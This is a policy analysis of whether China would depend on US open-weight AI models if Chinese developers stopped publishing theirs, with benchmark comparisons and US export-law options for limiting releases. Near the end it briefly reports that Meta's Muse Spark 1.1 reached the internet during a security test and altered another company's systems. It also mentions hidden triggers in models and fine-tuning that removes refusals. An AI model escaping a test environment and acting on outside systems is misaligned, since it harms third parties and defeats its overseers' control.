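Officials' reason for closing future models would affect who lost access. If they worried about foreign hackers or foreign competitors, closing the models to foreigners would be enough. If they worried about criminals inside China, they would have to close the models at home, which the October draft does not do. Neither worry is a reason to take models away from the PLA.

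Chinese companies could close their models sooner than the government could, because they don't need a new law. Rong reports that DeepSeek's latest funding round had grown to 100 billion yuan and that Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. Shareholders may ask why a company gives away a product it could sell. Webster writes that publishing models attracts investors and skilled staff, and that Chinese companies have too few advanced chips to train their next models and serve all the users they could win. A company that can't serve those users loses little by letting them run the model themselves. If Chinese companies get enough chips, that reason for publishing will weaken.

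## Whether US releases would become China's main source of capability

If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, users in China would turn to American open models only where those were better than whatever else they could still get. A leading laboratory could still get much more than a small firm, so it would have less reason to turn to them.

### Added capability

For a given user, define

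added capability = max(0, *U* − *B*)

where *U* is the score of the best US open-weight model and *B* is the score of the best alternative that the user can reach, from any country. The result is zero whenever the alternative is equally good or better, because the user can then ignore the American model and lose nothing.

In early work on Chinese LLaMA, the adapted 13B chatbot scored 41.5% on a Chinese exam, compared with 38.9% for the Chinese-made ChatGLM-6B. For a university that needed a model it could download, LLaMA therefore added 2.6 percentage points on that exam.

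The formula is an aid to thinking, not a measurement. It only works if both scores come from the same test. Even then, a ten-point gain on an index may mean a lot in one part of the scale and little in another. Users also care more about how a model does on their own tasks than about its average score.

Most published comparisons measure the gap between Chinese models and the best American models of any kind, nearly all of which are closed. That gap limits how much capability China could gain if American companies released more than they do now, but it does not show how much their current releases add.

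### The measured gaps

The most recent comparison of both kinds is by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. It uses the Progress Index, on which Artificial Analysis puts models from different years on one scale. For each leading open model, Raschka looked up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. These were the results on 3 December 2026:

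| Model | Weights | Score | Days since a closed model reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Closed, US | 368 | None (the leader) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Open, Chinese | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | Open, US | 323 | 177 |

On this index, a Chinese user who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro gains nothing from Ergo, because Ergo scores 323 to Kimi's 337 and the formula counts a negative difference as zero. The leading Chinese and American open models are about three months apart.

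US open-weight models were further behind in the spring. In a May analysis, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a score of 140.8 on its capabilities index, against 151.6 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The uncertainty ranges around the two scores did not quite overlap. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, whose weights the company had not published, scored 150.2, so a Chinese customer who paid for it got no more general ability than they could get from Kimi for free.

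Estimates of the larger gap, to the best American closed models, vary more. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports figures from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which focused on hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from how long a task each model can finish, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a second estimate for hacking.

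| Measured by | Period | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models, general ability | 8 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
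| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | 3 |

The Washington think tank CNAS put China 3 to 12 months behind the United States, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of *Red Lines* (2026). Almost every other estimate falls within that range.

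Well-informed people can disagree by months about how far the same Chinese model trails US ones. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Fedasiuk thought K3 had overturned the usual belief in a lag of six to eight months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, called it a very good model but put it at least four months behind and more likely six, partly because it probably does better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. By Raschka's method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

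### How firm the 14 points are

Whether Kimi or Ergo scores higher depends on the test. Amazon (2026) published scores for both models on twelve tests when it released Ergo on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on eight of the nine public tests. Its largest lead is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model works through a computer's command line, where it scored 63.3 to Ergo's 46.2. But Ergo leads on all three tests that Amazon assembled from its own business and kept out of the training data. On the one for software engineering, Ergo scored 65.4 to Kimi's 58.6, so it would add 6.8 points over Kimi on that kind of work.

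Amazon has an obvious interest in that result. Even if no test question leaked into the training data, engineers who spend months improving a model for Amazon's work will probably produce one that suits Amazon's tests. Any developer, by contrast, can practise for public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a study on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. According to the study, private tests may exaggerate the gap, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly.

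Doubling the gap would still leave Ergo behind Kimi, though. Ergo is also an open model, so the same correction would put it 90 points behind Fable 5.2 instead of 45, and Kimi 62 points behind instead of 31. The two would change places only if public tests overstate the capability of Chinese models more than that of American open models. Amazon's private tests provide some evidence of this but can't establish it.

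Kimi looks even stronger on a different index. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at 53, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

Kimi K3 did poorly at hacking, in which the PLA has an evident interest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never reached full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, whereas the best American models averaged 20 out of 41. Kimi K3 still beat Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on the same tests, but Zhipu has since released a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking and found that it could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received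 the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China conclude that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. Their main example, the Zhipu model that matched Mythos Preview in September, was five months behind, a modest change from six. The same passage implies that, if NIST was right that Zhipu's model was the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations, every American open model of the time was weaker and added nothing to a PLA hacking unit's capability.

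### Four users in three situations

The worked cases use Raschka's scores unchanged and assume that an American company publishes the weights of a model as good as Fable 5.2. Today that release would add 368 − 337 = 31 points for anyone in China able to run the model, including Moonshot.

Closing takes time to have an effect, because Kimi K3.1 Pro stays on people's computers whatever Beijing decides. So suppose that Chinese developers close their models now and look again in six months. Closed American models gained at most 45 points in the 177 days before 3 December. If all the leaders gain a slightly more cautious 40 points in the next six months, the scores are:

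| | Now | Six months after closing |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model | 337 | 377 |
| Last Chinese model published before closing | 337 | 337 |
| Best US open model, on the present trend | 323 | 363 |
| Hypothetical stronger US release | 368 | 408 |

The next table shows how much capability each of the two American releases would add for each user, assuming everyone can find or rent enough computing power. The present trend is listed first and the stronger release second.

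| User | Today | Closed to foreigners | Closed at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 0 / 31 | 0 / 31 | 0 / 31 |
| PLA institute that the state has approved | 0 / 31 | 0 / 31 | 0 / 31 |
| University that needs weights for its research | 0 / 31 | 0 / 31 | 26 / 71 |
| Small firm with an online service | 0 / 31 | 0 / 31 | 0 / 31 |
| Small firm without one | 0 / 31 | 0 / 31 | 26 / 71 |

The middle column is the same as the first. When developers close their models only to foreigners, people in China still have the newest Chinese model, which scores 377 in this example against 363 for the American one. The closure may still affect Chinese users indirectly. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that publishing weights lets Moonshot use the computing power that other companies have built up. Moonshot had to stop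 taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. If foreign hosts could no longer run the model, more foreign customers would compete with Chinese ones for Moonshot's own chips. Chinese users would then wait longer or pay more, but they would not get a worse model.

If Chinese developers stop releasing their weights, the effect on each user depends on whether it has another source of models. The laboratory has its own model, and the approved institute gets one from a contractor. The university is left with a model that has stopped improving, so the American release adds 363 − 337 = 26 points of capability. The small firm may not need weights at all. If it wants software to answer customers' emails, an online service running the newest Chinese model is enough, and the American release adds nothing.

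Two of the rows group together users whose situations differ. A laboratory that isn't the leader also loses access to its rivals' weights. If its own best model scored 357 when the leader's scored 377, it would gain 6 points from the ordinary American release. PLA researchers without state approval belong in the university's row, and the two Academy of Military Science researchers who worked on ChatBIT could easily have lacked that approval.

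The difference grows over time. If the American open model gains 40 points every half-year, it overtakes the last published Chinese one about two months after Chinese releases stop. It is 26 points ahead after six months and 66 after a year. Users could also look for open models from other countries, but the best known, France's Mistral Large 4, would not raise *B* much because it trailed Ergo on eleven of Amazon's twelve tests.

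However, the university could use the American model without depending on it. After six months it might well move all its work to that model for the extra 26 points. If American companies then stopped publishing models, the university would still have its copy, and even if it lost that, it could go back to Kimi K3.1 Pro. A survey might show nearly all Chinese universities using American models even when those models added only a few months of progress.

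### Hardware

Large models need much more memory than small ones, so a user may not have enough to run the best model on an index. The minimum chip counts below assume Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes each and cover only the weights, not the working memory each model also needs.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Bits per parameter | Gigabytes | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (US) | 13 | 16 | 26 | 1 |
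| gpt-oss-120b (US) | 120 | 4 | 60 | 1 |
| Muse Spark Open (US) | 816 | 4 | 408 | 6 |
| Ergo (US) | 1,100 | 4 | 550 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (Chinese) | 1,600 | 4 | 800 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | 2,800 | 4 | 1,400 | 18 |

These figures can make an American model the best choice today, even if Chinese developers close none of their models. H100s usually come in servers of eight, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. At 4 bits, Ergo fits on one such server with 90 gigabytes to spare, while DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 don't fit. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is as large as K3, a university department that has one server and must work offline can't use it, so the department's *B* is the score of some smaller Chinese model. If that model is Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Ergo would add capability on most kinds of work, since it beat GLM-5.3 on eleven of Amazon's twelve tests.

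The sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory asked for in May 2025 would have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for V4-Pro or Ergo but too little for Kimi K3. An army can buy more chips, but a department with one server usually can't, so this advantage of American models matters mainly to users with mid-sized budgets. The next Chinese release of the right size could also eliminate it.

Ergo may be awkward to run in China. TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), reported that Amazon had optimised the model for its own chips and that it was unclear how easily others could run it at first. A unit whose contractor builds on Huawei's chips would need to do more work to run it. Storing the weights in 4 bits can also reduce accuracy, so any of these models may score below its published result.

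Small firms mostly choose among much smaller models, where Chinese developers are strong. Wang Lingyi, writing on Huxiu in June 2026, placed Chinese models with fewer than 40 billion parameters in the world's top tier and reported that small Qwen3 models ran at a usable speed on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. There are also small American models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which needs 16 gigabytes, according to ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025).

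Beijing also has little reason to close small models, and the October draft would restrict them only in special cases. A firm that wants a model that runs on one graphics card could probably keep downloading new Chinese ones even after the largest were no longer available. The 26 points in the worked case would then overstate what the firm gained from American releases.

### What else the formula leaves out

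01.AI trained Yi using Llama's published design but none of its weights. The formula would not count that benefit, and it gives zero for leading laboratories, which gain the most from published methods because they have the chips and engineers to train a model from scratch. But a company can publish either its method or its weights without the other. Chinese laboratories also publish their methods, and American companies read them.

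In distillation, a laboratory trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. A laboratory with the teacher's weights can record the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, while queries to a closed model usually return only the text of the answer. The probabilities provide much more information about each choice. If the teacher gives one token 60% and another 35%, the student can be trained to treat both as reasonable.

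An open model can be a useful teacher even for a model that is stronger overall. Moonshot, for example, could train a future Kimi on Ergo's answers to very long tasks, on which Ergo scored 20.5 to Kimi's 13.1 in Amazon's private test. But a laboratory that can choose its teacher will usually prefer the strongest, and Fable 5.2 is 45 points above Ergo. The hypothetical release would let every leading Chinese laboratory use its own machines to study and distil a model as capable as the best closed one, and each would eventually gain more than the 31 points in the table.

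A PLA unit may distrust an American model because it can't prove that the model has no hidden trigger. One way to account for this distrust is to subtract a penalty from *U* before comparing models. A staff officer might accept an American model for secret planning only if it were at least 50 points better, so a 26-point advantage wouldn't be enough to replace the old Chinese model. For a student translating public documents, the penalty is close to zero. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, similarly warned Krywko about all open models whose origins nobody can examine, including the possibility that they send users' data home. A network with no internet connection prevents a model from sending data out but doesn't protect against a hidden trigger.

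Webster describes China's regulations on generative AI services hosted in the country as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. To comply, a firm that wants to offer the public a chatbot based on Ergo would have to do more fine-tuning and testing than a Chinese model needs. The main regulation, from 2023, applies to services for the public, so a university using the model only for its own research avoids most of this work.

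Distrust and regulation make American models less attractive than their benchmark scores imply, especially to the PLA and to firms with public products. The models are more valuable than their scores imply to laboratories that already have nearly everything else, because these laboratories can adopt the methods behind the models and distill from them.

### How open weights compare with other sources

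For the leading Chinese laboratories, domestic research and chips matter most. Ranking the two is of little use because a laboratory needs both to produce a model.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and some of the reduction in computing may have come from distillation or others' published methods. Even so, a laboratory needs very good engineers to come that close with so much less computing.

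More than one Chinese company has that ability. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the open-weight frontier. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index counted 30 notable Chinese models against 50 American ones and credited China with 41% of the top research papers.

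Access to chips determines how much of that talent the laboratories can use. Chan told Krywko that American export controls had constrained Chinese laboratories' computing capacity and that "they talk about it all the time". Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

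Distillation from closed American models comes next. The House committees go further and attribute much of China's apparent progress to it. The alleged extraction happened too late to explain most of the catching up before 2025, but it may explain more of Chinese models' gains since then. Distillation also has limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be one reason K3 is weak at hacking. A Chinese model can't learn to write exploits from the answers of an American model that refuses to write them.

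American open weights are now a less important source of capability for Chinese laboratories than distillation, because closed models are better models to learn from and laboratories that want a base model can use a better Chinese one. Open weights ranked higher in 2023 and 2024, when teams such as the one behind Chinese LLaMA could use them to save nearly all the cost of training. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the leading closed models when Meta released it, whereas Ergo was 175 days behind.

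Theft is the hardest source to rank because it belongs near the top of the list in potential, but on public evidence it has contributed less than distillation. A stolen copy of Fable 5.2 would give a Chinese laboratory the same 31 points as the hypothetical release, without giving them to its rivals. A stolen copy of a model that an American company had never released could be worth more. But the accusations that American officials and companies made in 2026 mostly concern Chinese operators collecting models' answers through accounts, which is not evidence that anyone copied the weights.

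If Chinese developers stopped releasing open weights, American open weights could be the best source of new capability within a few months for a Chinese university with no model supplier. Such a university doesn't train large models, so it gains little from training chips or from research that companies keep secret.

### The case for and against

The argument that China would come to rely on American releases depends on several premises, which different people have defended. Mark Witzke thinks China may decide that models with dangerous abilities shouldn't be public. Landay told Krywko that the next important open models might come from big American companies instead of Alibaba or Moonshot, but wouldn't predict that they would. Alexandr Wang of Meta expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open. If Mowshowitz is right that the best closed models are further ahead than benchmarks show,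 an American company that published one would give China a gain of more than 31 points.

Past behaviour also supports this view. When there was no equally good Chinese model, Chinese researchers took up Llama within weeks, adapted it cheaply and ignored the licence when it suited them. Nothing suggests they would be slower to do so again.

Fedasiuk's view leads to the opposite conclusion. If China has caught up, its laboratories and armed forces have nothing to gain from models that American companies consider safe to give away. Webster adds that Beijing has passed up several opportunities to stop open releases. The House committees, which are wary of China, found in November that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later, and on Amazon's software test it cost about 10% less per task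 than Kimi K3.1 Pro and took a third less time. The committees' finding may therefore already be too pessimistic about price, but Ergo still trails Kimi on most public tests.

The second side has the stronger argument about the laboratories and approved military users. Their *B* is the best Chinese model under every form of closing, and that model is now ahead of the American open models. The first side is right about a smaller group of people in China who need weights and have nobody to supply them.

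### When "main source" would be true

For that narrower group, American releases would become the main source of new capability if all of the following held for more than a few months:

- Chinese developers withheld weights at home, including models of the size these users can run.
- American companies went on publishing, and their models kept improving.
- The users needed the weights themselves and couldn't make do with an online service.
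- They had the hardware, and neither distrust nor Chinese rules kept them from using an American model.

US releases would become the main source of capability for China as a whole only if its leading laboratories fell behind American open models, which could happen even if those laboratories kept publishing their weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed model, and Ergo is about six months behind. If Chinese laboratories slipped to the nine months that Ahmed mentions while American open models stayed at six, the American models would be three months ahead of China's best. That lead would be about 20 points at the pace in the worked example, and the PLA, the universities and Moonshot itself would all gain from downloading the American models. China is therefore more likely to become dependent on American weights through a shortage of chips than through a decision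 to stop publishing Chinese weights.

A single American open-weight release as capable as the leading closed models would have the same effect temporarily. Under the assumptions above, Chinese laboratories would need four to five months to gain 31 points on their own, and less if they learned from the new model. US releases would remain the main source only if American companies kept publishing models at that level, which none does now.

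Beijing could also limit its universities' dependence on US models without letting Chinese developers openly release their newest models. If developers published each model six months late, the American lead over the Chinese models that universities could download would stay at 26 points instead of growing to 66 after a year. A three-month delay would cut the lead to about 6 points, and a two-month delay would eliminate it.

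## What limits on US releases would block and cost

An American company can publish a model's weights online without an export licence, even if it knows that the PLA will download them. Washington could change that, but the effect on a PLA institute would depend on what models it could get elsewhere.

### Why a published model needs no licence

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which commercial goods, software and technology need an export licence. *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR) excludes from these rules unclassified technology and software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include posting on a website that anyone can visit.

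The exclusion also means that the department's rules about dangerous customers don't cover published models. One of those rules lets officials require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it might reach a military-intelligence user in China. Officials could require a licence if Meta wanted to send such a user an unpublished model, but not if Meta posted the same model on Hugging Face and the user downloaded it, because a published model is not subject to the EAR.

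ChatBIT was built on the first LLaMA, which Meta gave only to researchers it had approved. They had no right to pass it on, so the model probably didn't count as published under US export rules when Meta released it. Later Llama licences let users share the weights on certain conditions, which a strict lawyer might call restrictions, but Commerce has not treated such conditions as a reason to control models that anyone can download.

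Commerce has already made two exceptions to the rule that published material is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Some encryption software remains subject to the EAR after publication, and so do files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun. Commerce could add a third for the weights of models above some level of ability.

US courts might rule against limits on releasing model weights. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who argued that requiring a licence to publish encryption code violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, and the government relaxed the rules, so the question was never settled. The argument may be weaker for weights, because people can read source code but not a list of 816 billion numbers. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating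 AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

### Attempts to change the rule, 2024 to 2025

The ENFORCE Act, which Michael McCaul promoted after the ChatBIT story, was the most direct attempt to limit releases. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in May 2024, but it expired with that Congress in January 2025. It would have given Commerce express authority over exports of AI systems that threaten national security, and removed obstacles that an older law on economic emergencies poses to controlling open models. Officials would still have had to write a rule and decide which models it covered before any release was banned.

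In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommended against restrictions for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify limits or to rule them out permanently, and proposed that the government collect and evaluate evidence and act if the risks grew. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* quotes the Biden administration's advice that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights". NTIA sensibly asked how much risk an open model adds beyond closed models and other existing technology. But monitoring can prevent harm only if officials recognise a dangerous model before its developer publishes it.

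In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, issued the "diffusion rule" on the worldwide spread of advanced chips and models. The rule created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models. Law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* says the category covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, another law firm summary, confirms that it excluded models whose weights were freely available.

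Open models also affected which closed models the rule covered. A closed model weaker than the best open one was exempt, however much computing had gone into it, so each stronger open release would have freed some closed models from control. A company could compare its closed model with a published one to see whether it needed a licence, though a contributor to the National Law Review expected this comparison to cause problems.

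In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Its AI Action Plan that July called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models, partly because they could become global standards, and left the choice between open and closed release to developers.

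### Where the law stood in late 2026

The administration applied export controls to AI models in 2026, but to closed ones. In a letter on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented, because the department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export. One of the two legal grounds was the rule on military-intelligence users, although the letter covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

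Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick let it supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the original order had needed no review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials can therefore act within days against a model on a company's servers, but they could not have had these models switched off for everyone if Anthropic had published the weights.

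An executive order in June also set up government testing before release, in which companies can voluntarily give officials up to 30 days' access to certain models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House left out American open-weight models when it described the testing framework to companies on 4 August. Xinhua, citing American press reports, added that open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. The details are hard to check because the White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

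Congress considered several stronger measures. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). A Senate draft would let Washington block unsafe ones (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary could also demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

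Another bill that advanced in September would instead promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

In early December there was no public sign that any of these bills had become law. No federal rule required Amazon to get a licence or pass a government test before it published Ergo.

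### A capability threshold

Commerce could require a licence to publish any model above a set level of ability. The rule's effect would depend mostly on that level. On the index used for the earlier comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, scores 337, Ergo scores 323, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scores 368. If the threshold were 337, American companies could publish a model as good as Kimi without a licence, but would need one to publish anything better.

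The limit would not deprive a well-equipped PLA institute of any model today, because no American company publishes a model that scores above 337. It would block a future release at Fable's level, which would gain the institute 31 points. The PLA would still have every American model below the limit, every older one, the published methods and its Chinese suppliers.

A threshold based on computing would be easier to enforce but would miss strong models. By the estimate used earlier for Llama 3.1, Meta would have reached the diffusion rule's threshold with Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion parameters for each token, only after

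10^26 ÷ (6 × 42 billion) ≈ 400 trillion tokens

or more than 25 times the text it used for Llama 3.1. Reinforcement learning adds some computing that this estimate leaves out, but probably not enough to close such a gap. Computing is a poor guide to ability when companies differ so much in how efficiently they use it.

Testing models for dangerous skills, such as hacking, would address officials' worries more directly. Testers would have to fine-tune the model first, as an enemy would, because a model that refuses to write an attack may write one after a day of further training. They would also have to decide what counts as dangerous, given that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, already turns Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

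Limits on US releases would mainly burden Americans who want the best model they can run and modify themselves. A start-up like Cursor would have no American base model better than Kimi. Academics could still query a stronger model through an API, but they couldn't examine its weights to learn why it behaves as it does. Allied governments that fine-tune Llama on their own secrets would need a separate arrangement for any model above the limit.

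### Delayed release

A company could instead keep a model closed for some months and then publish it. The delay would reduce the PLA's gain from the release because Chinese models would improve in the meantime. If they improve by 40 points every six months, as assumed earlier, a release at Fable's present level would add 31 points for a PLA institute today, 24 after one month, 11 after three and nothing after five. A mandatory 30-day wait would remove only about a fifth of the gain.

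Delaying Ergo in the same way would not keep a better model from China, because Ergo already scores below Kimi. If Amazon had to wait six months to release it, the best Chinese model would by then score about 377, and Ergo would be 54 points behind instead of 14. Few companies would choose it unless they distrusted Chinese models, and American developers might stop making open models if they expected every release to be out of date.

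Delaying a release has a separate benefit when the danger is hacking, because companies can use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before criminals get the model. The approved users of Mythos 5 in June were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Even a delay of one or two months could help protect software, provided users install the repairs.

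### Access for vetted users

Developers could also give a model only to people whose identity and purpose they had checked. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) look for options like this between open and closed release.

The June list of organisations approved to use Mythos 5 is one example of vetted access. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could monitor how those organisations used the model and cut off their access. A PLA institute could still try to collect the model's answers through false accounts, as American companies say Chinese laboratories have done, but it would not have the weights.

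Giving vetted users the weights would be more useful to them and much riskier. Even Muse Spark Open, at 408 gigabytes, fits on a portable drive. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 groups and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

These numbers are only illustrative, but the first LLaMA leaked after about a week. Export law would at least increase the penalty for leaking a model, although the PLA researcher who received the file would risk nothing. An unpublished model is subject to the EAR, so an American who knowingly sent a controlled one to the PLA could go to prison, whereas a Llama user who breaks Meta's terms risks a lawsuit.

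According to an essay on the law and security site Just Security, identity checks would destroy "the core of open access" and do little to reduce foreign risks. The checks would be hardest on small groups, which have no lawyers to fill in the forms. American universities would face a further problem, because giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export under US rules. A laboratory with one Chinese doctoral student might need a licence or have to keep that student away from the model. Allied governments would have less to complain about, since they would probably be among the first approved for access.

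The table applies the three limits to the worked cases from the previous section. The first column of figures is for a US release at Fable's present level. The second column assumes that China has closed its models at home and that American open models keep improving at their present rate. This second column applies to Chinese universities and to military researchers whom the state has not approved.

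| Limit on US releases | Points gained by an approved PLA institute from a release at Fable's level | Points gained by Chinese users with no supplier, six months after closure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 26 |
| No publication above 337 | 0 | 0 |
| Six-month delay | 0 | 0, rising to 26 after a year |
| Vetted users only | 0, or up to 31 after a leak | 0, or up to 26 after a leak |

The limits look effective in the first of those columns because it is based on a release that no American company has made or announced. With the releases American companies do make, the approved institute gains nothing, with or without limits. Restriction therefore guards against a possible future release, and its drawbacks depend on how many ordinary releases it also restricts.

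### The foreign-availability argument

An export control achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing from another country, and American export law has long reflected this. Under Commerce Department regulations, an item counts as available abroad if buyers can actually get it from a foreign source, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that controlling the American version would be ineffective.

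Open weights easily meet the quantity condition, because a file can be copied without limit. People disagree about their quality. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts Zhipu's GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price, and dates its release to 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. A foreign customer who lost Fable 5 that Friday could download a Chinese model the next day. The Chinese model was probably not as close a match as *Model Panic* suggests, since other tests put Chinese models several months behind, but it would have been good enough for many jobs.

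The foreign-availability argument also depends on who the user is. If Beijing kept its best models from foreigners, a university in Brazil, a Russian military institute and a criminal gang would all be left with Kimi K3.1 Pro, like the Chinese university in the earlier example. Once American open models had overtaken it, a US control would deny these users something they could not easily replace, and the argument would lose much of its force.

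If China stopped releasing its models openly and Washington restricted US releases in response, the restriction would hardly affect the PLA, whose use of Llama started the debate. An approved institute would still have the newest Chinese model, which would be better than any American open one. The restriction would work best against third countries and criminals, although Beijing could supply governments it regarded as friendly.

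If a rule tied the American threshold to the best foreign open model, the permitted level would rise with each Chinese release. Once Chinese companies stopped publishing, it would stay at 337 and become more restrictive each month. That might suit officials who feared criminal use, but it would be a mistake if they hoped the rest of the world would switch to American models.

### The case for limits

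The best argument for limits is that publication is permanent. An official who restricts a model by mistake can lift the restriction later, as Lutnick did after 18 days, but nobody can retrieve a dangerous model once it is published. Even *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Nvidia's July 2026 letter in favour of open models, concedes that developers cannot control weights they have published. Opponents can reply that restriction may have lasting effects too, because developers who spend two years building software around Qwen will not switch back simply because the restriction is lifted.

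Advocates also object to a gap in the present rules. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that exempting published weights leaves most open development outside export control. As the regulation is worded, a company could free a closed model from control by publishing its weights, which would also make them available to the PLA. The gap has mattered less than it might because companies have strong commercial reasons not to publish their best models, but it would matter a great deal if a company near the frontier decided to do so.

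MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks banning open models would be terrible but wants the government to test them like closed ones. During a security test, a contractor's mistake let Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, from government testing just because Meta planned to publish the weights. This argument is hard to rebut. If anything, the open version needs more testing, since Meta can't fix every copy after release.

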